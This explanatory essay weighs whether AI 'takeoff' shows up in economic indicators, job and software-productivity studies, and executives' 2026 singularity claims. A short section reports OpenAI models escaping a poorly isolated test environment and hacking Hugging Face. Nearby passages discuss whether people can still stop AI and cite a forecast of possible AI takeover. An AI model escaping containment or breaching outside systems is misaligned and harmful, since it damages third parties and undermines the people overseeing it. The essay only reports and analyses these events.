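The simulated values after 2019 do not follow the old trend upward or downward. They vary around the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat in that year. Finally, the researchers compare the latest one-year average with the simulated ones:

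| Position among the simulated values | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At or below the 20th percentile | Contradictory evidence |
| Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Neutral evidence |
| From the 80th up to the 95th percentile | Mild evidence |
| At or above the 95th percentile | Strong evidence |

The lab's copy of June 10, 2026 gives these results:

| Indicator | Verdict | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
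| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | High, but not decisively so |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continued its long rise |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
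| Highest such share in any sector | Neutral | Below its peak earlier in the century |
| Information equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets | Strong | Continued its long rise |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
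| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The supply-chain measures show what share of the money spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting all of the product's suppliers. If machines could build more machines with no human labor at any stage, that share would be 100 percent.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong as of May, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. These counts come from an August copy, by which time the lab had renamed the project the Transformation Tracker. Phil Trammell, an economist on the project, writes that macroeconomic data still show little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

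### What "strong" means

The two series with strong verdicts had been rising for a long time and simply kept rising. Three invented series, all at 100 in 2010, show how the 2010 comparison level makes this possible. Suppose that, by chance, a one-year average exceeds its expected level by 3.4 points one time in five and by 6.6 points one time in twenty.

| Series | Value in 2026 | Distance from 2010 level | Distance from old trend | Verdict |
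|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 point a year throughout | 116 | +16 | 0 | Strong |
| Flat until 2023, then rises by 1 point a year | 103 | +3 | +3 | Neutral |
| Falls by 1 point a year until 2023, then rises by 1 point a year | 90 | −10 | +6 | Contradictory |

The only series with no break gets the strongest verdict. By 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, it was already 10 points above its 2010 level and would have qualified as strong. The series that reversed direction in 2023 has the clearest break, and it is evidence against takeoff.

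Stanford's researchers deliberately require an indicator that has been falling for years to recover its lost ground before it counts as evidence, but they count the persistence of a rising trend as evidence in itself. One argument for this is that if capital's share has to approach 100 percent in a takeoff, a share that keeps rising is at least moving in the predicted direction, whereas one that stalled would be a problem for the theory. The lab also says that its indicators can be consistent with a takeoff without proving that one is coming.

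Neither of the two strong verdicts shows a departure from the past trend, and both trends began long before modern AI. One could look for a break by running the same simulations around the extrapolated trend and publishing those verdicts beside the current ones. An indicator that was strong by both standards would be much more interesting than the two that are strong now.

### Twelve indicators at once

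Some of the twelve verdicts should be positive by chance. If every series were flat and independent of the others, each would have a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong verdict, including a 5 percent chance of a strong one. On average, 2.4 of the twelve verdicts would be mild or strong. The chance of five or more such verdicts would be 7 percent, and the chance of two or more strong ones would be 12 percent.

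The indicators aren't independent, though. Both productivity measures are calculated from output, electricity overlaps with total energy use, and two of the capital measures include software. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together. In the extreme case where the twelve indicators were six identical pairs, the chance of at least two strong verdicts would rise from 12 to 26 percent.

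These calculations also assume that the series have no trend, but the two with strong verdicts do. A series that has risen steadily for decades will almost always get a strong verdict, with or without AI. Of the other ten indicators, three get a mild verdict and none gets a strong one. Ten flat, independent series would produce at least three positive verdicts about a third of the time, so these remaining results are close to what we would expect by chance.

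A proper joint test would simulate all twelve series together, keep their correlations, and count how often the simulations produced results as extreme as the real ones.

Revisions are another reason for caution. American statisticians publish an initial estimate of each quarter's GDP, revise it twice within a few months, and revise it again in later annual updates as better data arrive. The latest one-year average relies on the figures most likely to change, while the trend up to 2019 relies on data that have already been revised many times. Suppose output growth needs to reach 5.0 percent for a strong verdict, and the first estimate is 5.2. A revision to 4.7 would change the verdict from "strong" to "mild", although nothing in the economy had changed. Saving each month's original data and checking the verdicts again a few years later would show how reliable the tracker is as an early warning.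 Interest rates don't have this problem, since analysts can take them directly from bond prices.

### What a neutral verdict can hide

The verdict can be neutral even if AI has raised growth. Suppose annual growth averages 2.5 percent and usually varies by about 1.5 points either way. If AI permanently added one percentage point, growth would average 3.5 percent. After ten years the economy would be 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, but a typical year would be at only about the 75th percentile and get a neutral verdict. Because the tracker's test uses one-year averages, a decade of such years would not produce a stronger verdict. A test of the ten-year average would detect the change much more easily, since good and bad years partly cancel out, but nobody could run it until ten years had passed.

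Observers also disagree about whether the effects are delayed or unmeasured. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, an October commentary, Messer (2026) expects the productivity data to stay flat until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start using it to build things. The economist Michael Spence, quoted in *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely appear in the statistics.

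Messer's explanation is easier to test, because the growth figures should eventually change if he is right. Spence's could hold even if the figures stayed flat indefinitely, so it needs support from another measurement. That could come from Nordhaus's check on industries that use information technology, although his results end in 2014, or from the Stanford lab's planned indicator of productivity growth outside the standard accounts. Records of individual firms and jobs might provide more immediate evidence.

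## Indicators from firms, jobs and software

Analysts looking for a break in national output have to compare it with a forecast, because there is no otherwise identical country without AI. Records of individual firms and jobs allow a more direct comparison, between people whose work AI affects a great deal and people whose work it hardly affects. By 2026, researchers had made such comparisons for young workers and for programmers, and found large changes in both groups. They disagree about what caused the change among young workers. The change among programmers is largest in the writing of code and shrinks at each later step, up to people using the software.

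### A comparison group as the baseline

Economists call this method difference in differences. Suppose an insurance company has two offices and gives an AI tool to only one of them, in June:

| Claims handled per week | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the tool | 92 | 100 | 130 |
| Office without it | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The estimated effect is the first office's gain after May minus the second office's gain:

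(130 − 100) − (88 − 80) = 22 claims a week

The second office's gain of 8 serves as an estimate of what the first office would have gained anyway, so anything that helped both offices equally, such as better weather, cancels out.

The January figures show whether the two offices' claims were growing at the same pace before June. Both offices gained 8 claims between January and May, which is reassuring. If the first office had handled only 70 claims in January, it would already have been gaining 30 every four months, and the calculation would still give 22 even though its growth had not changed.

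Earlier data can't rule out some other event in June that affected only the first office, such as a new manager. The tool might also affect the comparison group. If the company moves 5 claims a week from the slower office to the faster one, the estimate rises by 10 even though the company's total is unchanged.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known test of this kind uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms present in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. The dated event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

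By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. The gap between them is:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19 percent

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs. More than half of that gap could have disappeared if employment in the exposed jobs had held steady, so the growth in the less exposed jobs matters nearly as much as the decline in the exposed ones.

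Workers over 30 in the exposed occupations have no similar gap, which counts against explanations that should affect everyone in those jobs, such as a slump in the technology industry. The gap for young workers also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

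The totals hardly show any of this. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment across all ages grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

The decline came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not start to leave or lose those jobs more often than others. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly used it to help with their own work. This pattern fits AI replacing junior labor and is harder to explain by interest rates or the pandemic.

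The earlier trend makes it harder to attribute the decline to ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and then fell another 17 points. The relative decline was no faster after the release, averaging about 4.7 points a year compared with 5.4 points a year between mid-2020 and the release.

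Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a return to normal after the pandemic should have stopped at the old level, whereas the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good reason to think a different cause took over. But if the slope didn't change much when it did, we can't date the change from the curve alone.

The comparison also depends on education. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if graduates had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation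 in the least exposed fifth.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it reached 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The interval around the survey estimate runs from a 6-point gap to a 1-point gap in the other direction. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found work at new or small firms that the payroll sample misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as a measurement of AI's causal effect.

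### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that this overlap has misled researchers. Remote work makes junior employees harder to supervise and slows their learning from colleagues, so firms have less reason to hire them. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

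They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They first related the junior share of hires to each exposure separately, then included both in one equation:

change in junior share = a × remote-work exposure + b × AI exposure + other factors

For hires grouped by state and occupation, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with these changes in the junior share:

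| Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| Generative AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

The combined estimate relies on occupations where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks have fairly high AI exposure but can't easily work from home, while lawyers and family therapists can work remotely but have lower AI exposure. If junior hiring falls more among lawyers than among tellers, the estimate attributes more of the decline to remote work.

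Lambert and Schindler also looked at which employers had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. Those employers later shifted away from junior workers by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than others with similar exposure to remote work and AI. This is better evidence than exposure alone because it reflects what firms did. They had no equally broad record of which firms adopted AI, so they could not run the same test for AI.

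Allowing for remote work makes much less difference in the payroll data, where the 18-point gap falls to 15 or 17 points, depending on the measure of remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and classified seniority by job titles and work history, whereas the payroll researchers used age. A 40-year-old who changes careers could be junior in the résumé data but not in the payroll data.

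Sources also disagree about when the decline began. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says it began about six months before ChatGPT's release. He bases this on Lambert and Schindler's chart, as he explains in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, but Lambert and Schindler themselves describe a downward break from late 2022. Even a decline starting then is hard to attribute to AI, since few firms could have reorganized their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

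Other evidence also favors remote work over AI as an explanation for new workers' difficulties. According to OPB, the New York Fed found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

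None of this rules out an effect of AI. Firms that adopted remote work may have been quicker to adopt AI later. If so, the two causes would reinforce each other, and an equation that only adds their separate effects would misestimate how much each contributed. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and they claim only to explain the balance between junior and senior hiring up to then.

### Why unemployment can look different

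Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the government's monthly Current Population Survey. The slower changes in unemployment aren't clear evidence of an effect from AI either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment had risen over three years both for young graduates and for young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* reports that graduates' position relative to other workers had been worsening since before generative AI.

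These findings and the 19 percent gap in the payroll data can both be true, because people who can't get one job often take another. The decline in exposed jobs lowered total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percent, but growth in other jobs offset most of that, leaving a fall of about 2 percent. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but manages a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Unemployment is therefore a good test of whether AI has put large numbers of young people out of work, but a poor test of whether it has changed which jobs they get.

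### From more code to more software

Researchers can follow the same programming work through several stages. Developers write lines of code, save related changes as a commit, and submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. Eventually they may package the project as a release.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the earlier date because someone who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. Both developers also had to be active on the matching date, because people tend to try new tools when they are already busy. As a check, they ran the same test on two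 tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects.

After developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own, their output compared with what it would have been as follows:

| Stage | Estimated output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
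| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer can therefore report a 180 percent increase in coding activity while shipping only 30 percent more releases, and both figures can be right. To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work such as reviewing:

gain at next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

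A is the gain at the previous stage, θ is how strongly the next stage responds to a small change in A, and σ is how easily extra code can substitute for human work. The estimated value of σ is 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for review. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent at the second stage, 9 percent at the third and 4 percent at the fourth. With the same θ, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the second stage by only 26 percent.

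An analyst whose measurements usually vary by 5 percent would easily see the break in the first series and probably miss it in the fourth. How much the break fades depends on human work staying fixed at the later stages, so better automated review could preserve much more of the gain.

The final stage is use by the public, which Demirer and colleagues measured through ratings or downloads on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, though SourceForge changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

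The gains also don't translate directly into industry totals, because they are averages of developers' individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but their total commits rise by only 12 percent. The study also looks at public projects, so it misses most of the software that companies write for their own use.

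### One company's attempt to double its output

Private company records fill part of that gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit their AI use, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

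Output hardly changed when the target was announced, but ten months later it had reached about twice its old level. The researchers dated each developer's first use of AI from the tools' own logs, which are more reliable than Anthropic's polls of staff about their own productivity. Developers submitted about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. After adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, the researchers found a gain of about 50 percent at actual levels of use, so AI may not account for the entire doubling.

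Because people adopted the tools at different times, the company's total couldn't show a sharp break. If a tenth of the developers start using AI each month and each immediately becomes 12 percent more productive, the total rises steadily by 1.2 percent of its starting level each month for ten months. An analyst who assumed that everyone started using the tools on the day of the announcement would have missed most of the effect.

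A target can also change what a measurement means. For example, engineers who need more pull requests could split one piece of work into two. He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger, and that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews came to cover more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality. It is still unclear whether twice as many merged changes meant twice as much useful software.

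### When the measurement changes

In November 2025 the US Census Bureau broadened the question about AI in its survey of firms, and the share reporting that they used AI rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. Most or all of that rise came from the new question. Employ America gives the share as 3.7 percent in September 2023, when the survey first asked. At the average rate from then until the change, an 8-point rise would have taken almost three years, so the data appear to show a level jump of that size.

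When a question about AI use is broadened, a firm's answer can change from no to yes even if its use of AI hasn't changed. Suppose a furniture maker's accountant uses a chatbot but nobody in the workshop does. The firm might truthfully answer no when asked whether it uses AI to make its products, and yes a month later when asked whether it uses AI anywhere in the business.

The best way to measure the effect of new wording is to randomly assign half the firms to each version in the same month. If this wasn't done, an analyst should treat the answers as two separate series. Comparing their slopes is safer than comparing their levels, but still risky, because AI may be spreading at different speeds in offices and workshops.

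Changes in how researchers summarize data can mislead readers in the same way. In earlier versions of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasized an estimate that adjusted for events at each firm, which was 13 percent with data up to July 2025. Comparing that with the new figure of 19 percent suggests that the gap widened by 6 points in eleven months. On the simpler measure they now use, the gap widened by 4 points, from 15 to 19 percent. That is slightly slower than the average pace since ChatGPT came out, even though AI models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

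Survey results can also change because of weighting, even when the questions stay the same. Statisticians weight responses so that the sample represents the whole population, and the Census Bureau revised the population figures behind the 2024 American Community Survey using a better method for estimating migration. The bureau advised users to compare percentages and averages instead of totals where possible. This matters for the payroll comparison, which concerns changes in the number of jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted survey responses without weights, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew from about 2 points to 5. The unweighted figure isn't necessarily correct, but the difference shows how much of the disagreement could come from the weights.

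Missing records can also create an apparent break in the data. Demirer and colleagues found missing dates and incomplete commit counts in a popular public archive of GitHub activity, especially after mid-2024. If such an archive captured 80 percent of activity one year and all of it the next, commits would appear to rise by 25 percent even if the true number had not changed. The researchers avoided this problem by downloading developers' histories directly from GitHub.

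Before accepting a break, an analyst should check whether the questionnaire, the weights or the software that collects the records changed around that date. It also helps to calculate the series twice, once using only firms that were present throughout and once including firms that entered or left. The fixed group excludes startups, while a shift in the changing group may only reflect a different mix of firms. Finally, the analyst can check a series that comes from the same collection system but that AI should not affect. If the number of firms reporting that they own a delivery van jumps in the same month as AI use, the jump in AI use probably reflects a change in the survey more than a change in the firms.

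## Is the break a finding or a label?

An apparent break can come from a new survey question, which changes the data, or from a new name, which changes how people read the same data. Once commentators start calling a period a takeoff or a singularity, they can usually find some metric that turned upward at about the right time and a baseline flat enough to make the turn look sharp. The name then sounds like the result of a test, although it guided the choice of metric and baseline. Other analysts choose a metric and a baseline first, then look for a departure and name it afterwards.

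The claim that takeoff began in 2024 could be a finding or a label. We can tell which by asking what its proponents would have accepted as evidence against it.

### The declarations of 2026

In an interview released on July 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

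The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Elon Musk had made the same claim on X a few weeks earlier. It also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity," and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who dismissed such talk as "made up."

Altman also said that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. This makes his claim hard to read as one about a break. If ability grows exponentially at rate g, then s years from any date t it will have multiplied by:

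e^(g(t + s)) / e^(gt) = e^(gs)

The date t cancels out, so the curve looks the same from every point on it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this argument without the algebra in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. From any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. On the most charitable reading, Altman uses "singularity" to name a stretch of the curve. That is a legitimate use of the word, but then no measurement of a break could support or refute his claim.

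He was more specific in June 2025, when he wrote that "the takeoff has started." He predicted AI systems that produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots commonly doing physical work by 2027. The 2026 prediction has held up well, at least in mathematics. But someone who expected AI to keep improving at its old pace could have made the same prediction, so its success doesn't show that a takeoff had started.

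Musk cited incidents in which AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes an expert who thinks the Hugging Face breach doesn't prove the claim. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the breach happened because the test was incompetently isolated, and that isolating it is a routine job for people who know networks. This may be too dismissive of what the models did once they were out, but poor isolation and capable models can both be part of the explanation. A first incident of its kind also has no baseline, so it can show that an ability exists but not that progress has changed pace.

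### What would make the claim false

Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. He then tries several definitions himself and concludes that AI meets none of them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses a weaker one, the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. The definitions lead to very different tests:

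| Meaning of "singularity" | What would make the claim false | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Research goes no faster with AI than without it | Probably true, at least at Anthropic |
| AI develops its successors without people | People still direct the research | False |
| AI is beyond human control | People can still stop it | Disputed |
| Nobody can predict AI progress | Old trends still predict new results | False for the public ECI |
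| AI far surpasses people at all intellectual work | People still do some of it better | False |
| The economy grows by more than 20 percent a year | Growth stays below 20 percent | False |

The only definition that AI clearly seems to meet counts any speedup from the technology itself, and that is too weak. Crowcroft points out that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that programmers have long used compilers and debuggers to write better software. By that definition, the computing singularity happened decades ago.

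The second definition is close to Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, and the company wrote, "We are not there yet." Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reach the same conclusion and add that AI can't yet learn while people are using it.

Marcus argues that people could still shut AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. He also notes that someone at OpenAI launched, without the usual safeguards, the test that led to the breach. This shows that people could have prevented that incident, but it is weaker evidence that they will be able to stop every later one, particularly if they don't notice it in time.

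For the fifth definition, Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. As of the summer, he counted at most two that AI could do, though mathematical results from the following months might raise that number. The definition requires AI to be far better than people at everything, so even eight out of ten wouldn't be enough.

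A person who declares a singularity must therefore choose between a definition that AI met long ago and several that it hasn't met yet. The claim still has meaning, and there are better arguments for using such a name than the executives gave. Four positions cover most of what the participants say about when a name is justified, though the participants don't group themselves this way and some hold more than one position.

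### Waiting for a test that can fail

On the strictest view, nobody should announce a break until a test chosen in advance has rejected the old trend. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey asks why so few people demand that AI forecasters specify when they would admit to being wrong. He argues that METR's time-horizon trend has a growth rate but no such condition. If horizons grow faster or slower than expected, an analyst can adjust the rate and keep the same kind of curve.

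As an alternative he borrows a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed to predict the end of financial bubbles. With H as the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its standard form is:

H = A + (T − t)^m × [B + D × cos(ω × ln(T − t) + φ)]

T is the date of a predicted change of regime, and the exponent m determines how H approaches that date. If m is 1 and D is 0, H follows a straight line, which is METR's ordinary exponential growth. If m is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, growth keeps accelerating until T. The cosine adds pauses and spurts that get closer together as T approaches. A adjusts the height of the curve, D adjusts the size of the spurts, and ω and φ adjust their timing.

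A forecast from this model can fail in three ways: the fitted m might be outside the range from 0 to 1, the spurts might be missing, or T might pass without incident. Runchey promises in writing to drop the hypothesis for time horizons if a competent analyst fits the model within twelve months and finds either of the first two failures. He doesn't fit it himself, because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters. He also has little reason to expect AI companies to produce the same regular oscillations as traders, so a missing oscillation could refute Sornette's model while providing little evidence about AI. Even so, the executives' claims include no comparable promise.

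Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five broader tests. He would look for a break if simple scaling models stopped predicting performance, if AI improved its own training without oversight, if harm grew faster than audits could reduce it, if computing power and data stopped being limits, or if schools, courts and labor markets were overwhelmed within months. These are sensible things to watch, but none has a numerical threshold, so two people could apply all five to the same year and disagree about every one.

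The best argument for waiting is the long record of false alarms, including the high rate that Ho and colleagues found in their own simulations. But waiting also delays the detection of a real change. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and its rate suddenly doubles. A new record comes out every three months, and the test requires two in a row at least 6 points above the old trend line. The first three records are 3.5, 7 and 10.5 points above it, so the test detects the change after nine months. By then AI has made as much progress as it would have made in eighteen months at the old rate.

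### Trusting the mechanism

A second position is that a good causal explanation can justify calling something a break before the curve shows one. Runchey also gives the best argument for this position, although he wants tests too. Sornette holds that the largest events in many systems come from mechanisms that don't operate in ordinary times, such as a feedback loop that starts only above some threshold. If AI takeoff is like that, no analysis of earlier data could predict it. Bomber speeds, for example, contained no sign of the intercontinental missile, but progress in rockets did.

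Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, applies this kind of reasoning to six days in November, when Anthropic announced a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He admits that nobody has independently checked several of the week's results. He relies instead on a pattern of AI producing new knowledge and people using some of it to build better AI.

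One of his examples shows how much a loop like this has to prove. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, where the previous bound was about 2.37. Independent mathematicians have since written up the argument. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, and AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the saving would be:

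10,000^(2.37 − 2.25) = 3.0 times

That would make AI much faster if the new method had the same overhead as the old ones. But methods with record exponents usually have so much overhead that they are slower than ordinary multiplication at any size people use. So a real discovery about the basic operation of AI may not speed it up at all.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One of his reasons in September was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, which is harder to defend after METR's assessment of Anthropic. His larger argument still holds, because a loop can speed up progress and then fade. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into its own production,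 as iron tools are for making iron. Its author, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes this from AI that controls the development of its successors with little practical oversight, and thinks public debate often confuses the two.

In November, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that if Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. This treats a measurement as a label, because the doubling comes from the threshold in the company's safety policy, not from its definition of recursive self-improvement. A company could double its pace with people still involved in every project.

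*AI 2027* puts the mechanism first more carefully. Critics objected that its forecasting models had so many adjustable parameters that the authors could have produced almost any date. Its defenders answer that the scenario came from general arguments that AI might soon matter a great deal, not from those models. The authors wrote down concrete events that would follow from these arguments, then checked whether the events would require an enormous break from existing trends.

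This is a good but modest defense of the scenario. A check is useful only if a bad scenario would have failed it, and a forecaster who can adjust many parameters can make most scenarios pass. One author conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat toward his existing beliefs. He also said that the modeling had moved his forecast, first earlier and then somewhat later, so it did more than justify what he already believed. Readers who treated the supporting research as a derivation of the dates gave them more weight than the method could support.

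### Choosing the metric and the time scale

Others think the question of whether AI is continuous has no general answer. Makrehchi instead asks where AI is on both the ordinary curve and the singular one, since most uses of AI fit the pattern of earlier technologies while a few extreme ones may not. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research probably won't happen in one recognizable event, and that in an important sense it is already happening. On that view, any date for the break is chosen for convenience.

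The evidence about spending makes the best case for this position. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* explains that Garicano and Imas attributed much of the acceleration to spending and also found that each unit of progress was costing more. If a company triples its annual spending to double its annual progress, its progress per dollar falls by a third. Someone waiting for powerful AI should care about progress per year, but someone asking whether the process can sustain itself should care more about progress per dollar.

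The time scale matters in the same way, because two years of fast growth look like a slope in monthly data but like a step on a chart covering a century.

A claim of continuity relative to some metric isn't arbitrary, because it can still be wrong. The Great Eastern's lead depended on the chosen curve, but anyone can check the figure each curve gives, and the hyperbola's prediction turned out badly. Problems arise when people choose the metric after seeing the results, or quietly change it when it stops supporting their claim.

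### Acting before the proof

The fourth position is that people may have to act on a provisional label because proof would come too late. Mowshowitz argues that everyone should prepare for the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, though he thinks people who treat it as the baseline are overreacting. He reports that Paul Christiano went further in a November interview, where he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

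The reasoning doesn't require anyone to believe that takeoff has begun. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when:

probability of the loss > C/L

A precaution that costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 50 is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 4 percent. Insisting on 95 percent confidence before acting is usually the wrong standard for a decision like this.

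The objection is that provisional names tend to become permanent. If a government creates an emergency office for the singularity, its staff will have jobs that depend on there being a singularity. Precautions can also do harm that C does not include. Hyperdimensional raises the concern that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in AI research, or progress in biomedicine. Mowshowitz partly addresses this by saying that a plan which fails if the crucial events come later than 2027 is also a bad plan. Giving the name an expiry date would also help, because somebody would have to make the case again to keep it.

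This argument depends very little on the name. Policymakers need a probability and an estimate of the loss, and they can have both while disagreeing about whether to call the present a takeoff.

### Progress that becomes clear only later

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that measurements could settle the question while takeoff is happening. In September 2026, he responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research Claude leads by listing six things that people conflate, although evidence of one is not evidence of the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

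Narayanan's main precedent is software. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, the amount of software would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They ship moderately faster and still need people, and the benefit to users is unclear. This agrees with what Demirer and colleagues found. Narayanan expects the same as AI takes over research tasks, with no "phase change" when the line on Anthropic's chart approaches 100 percent.

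He also describes a paradox in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who use the same models may converge on the same ideas. Organizations end up maximizing productivity instead of true progress because productivity is easy to see and progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

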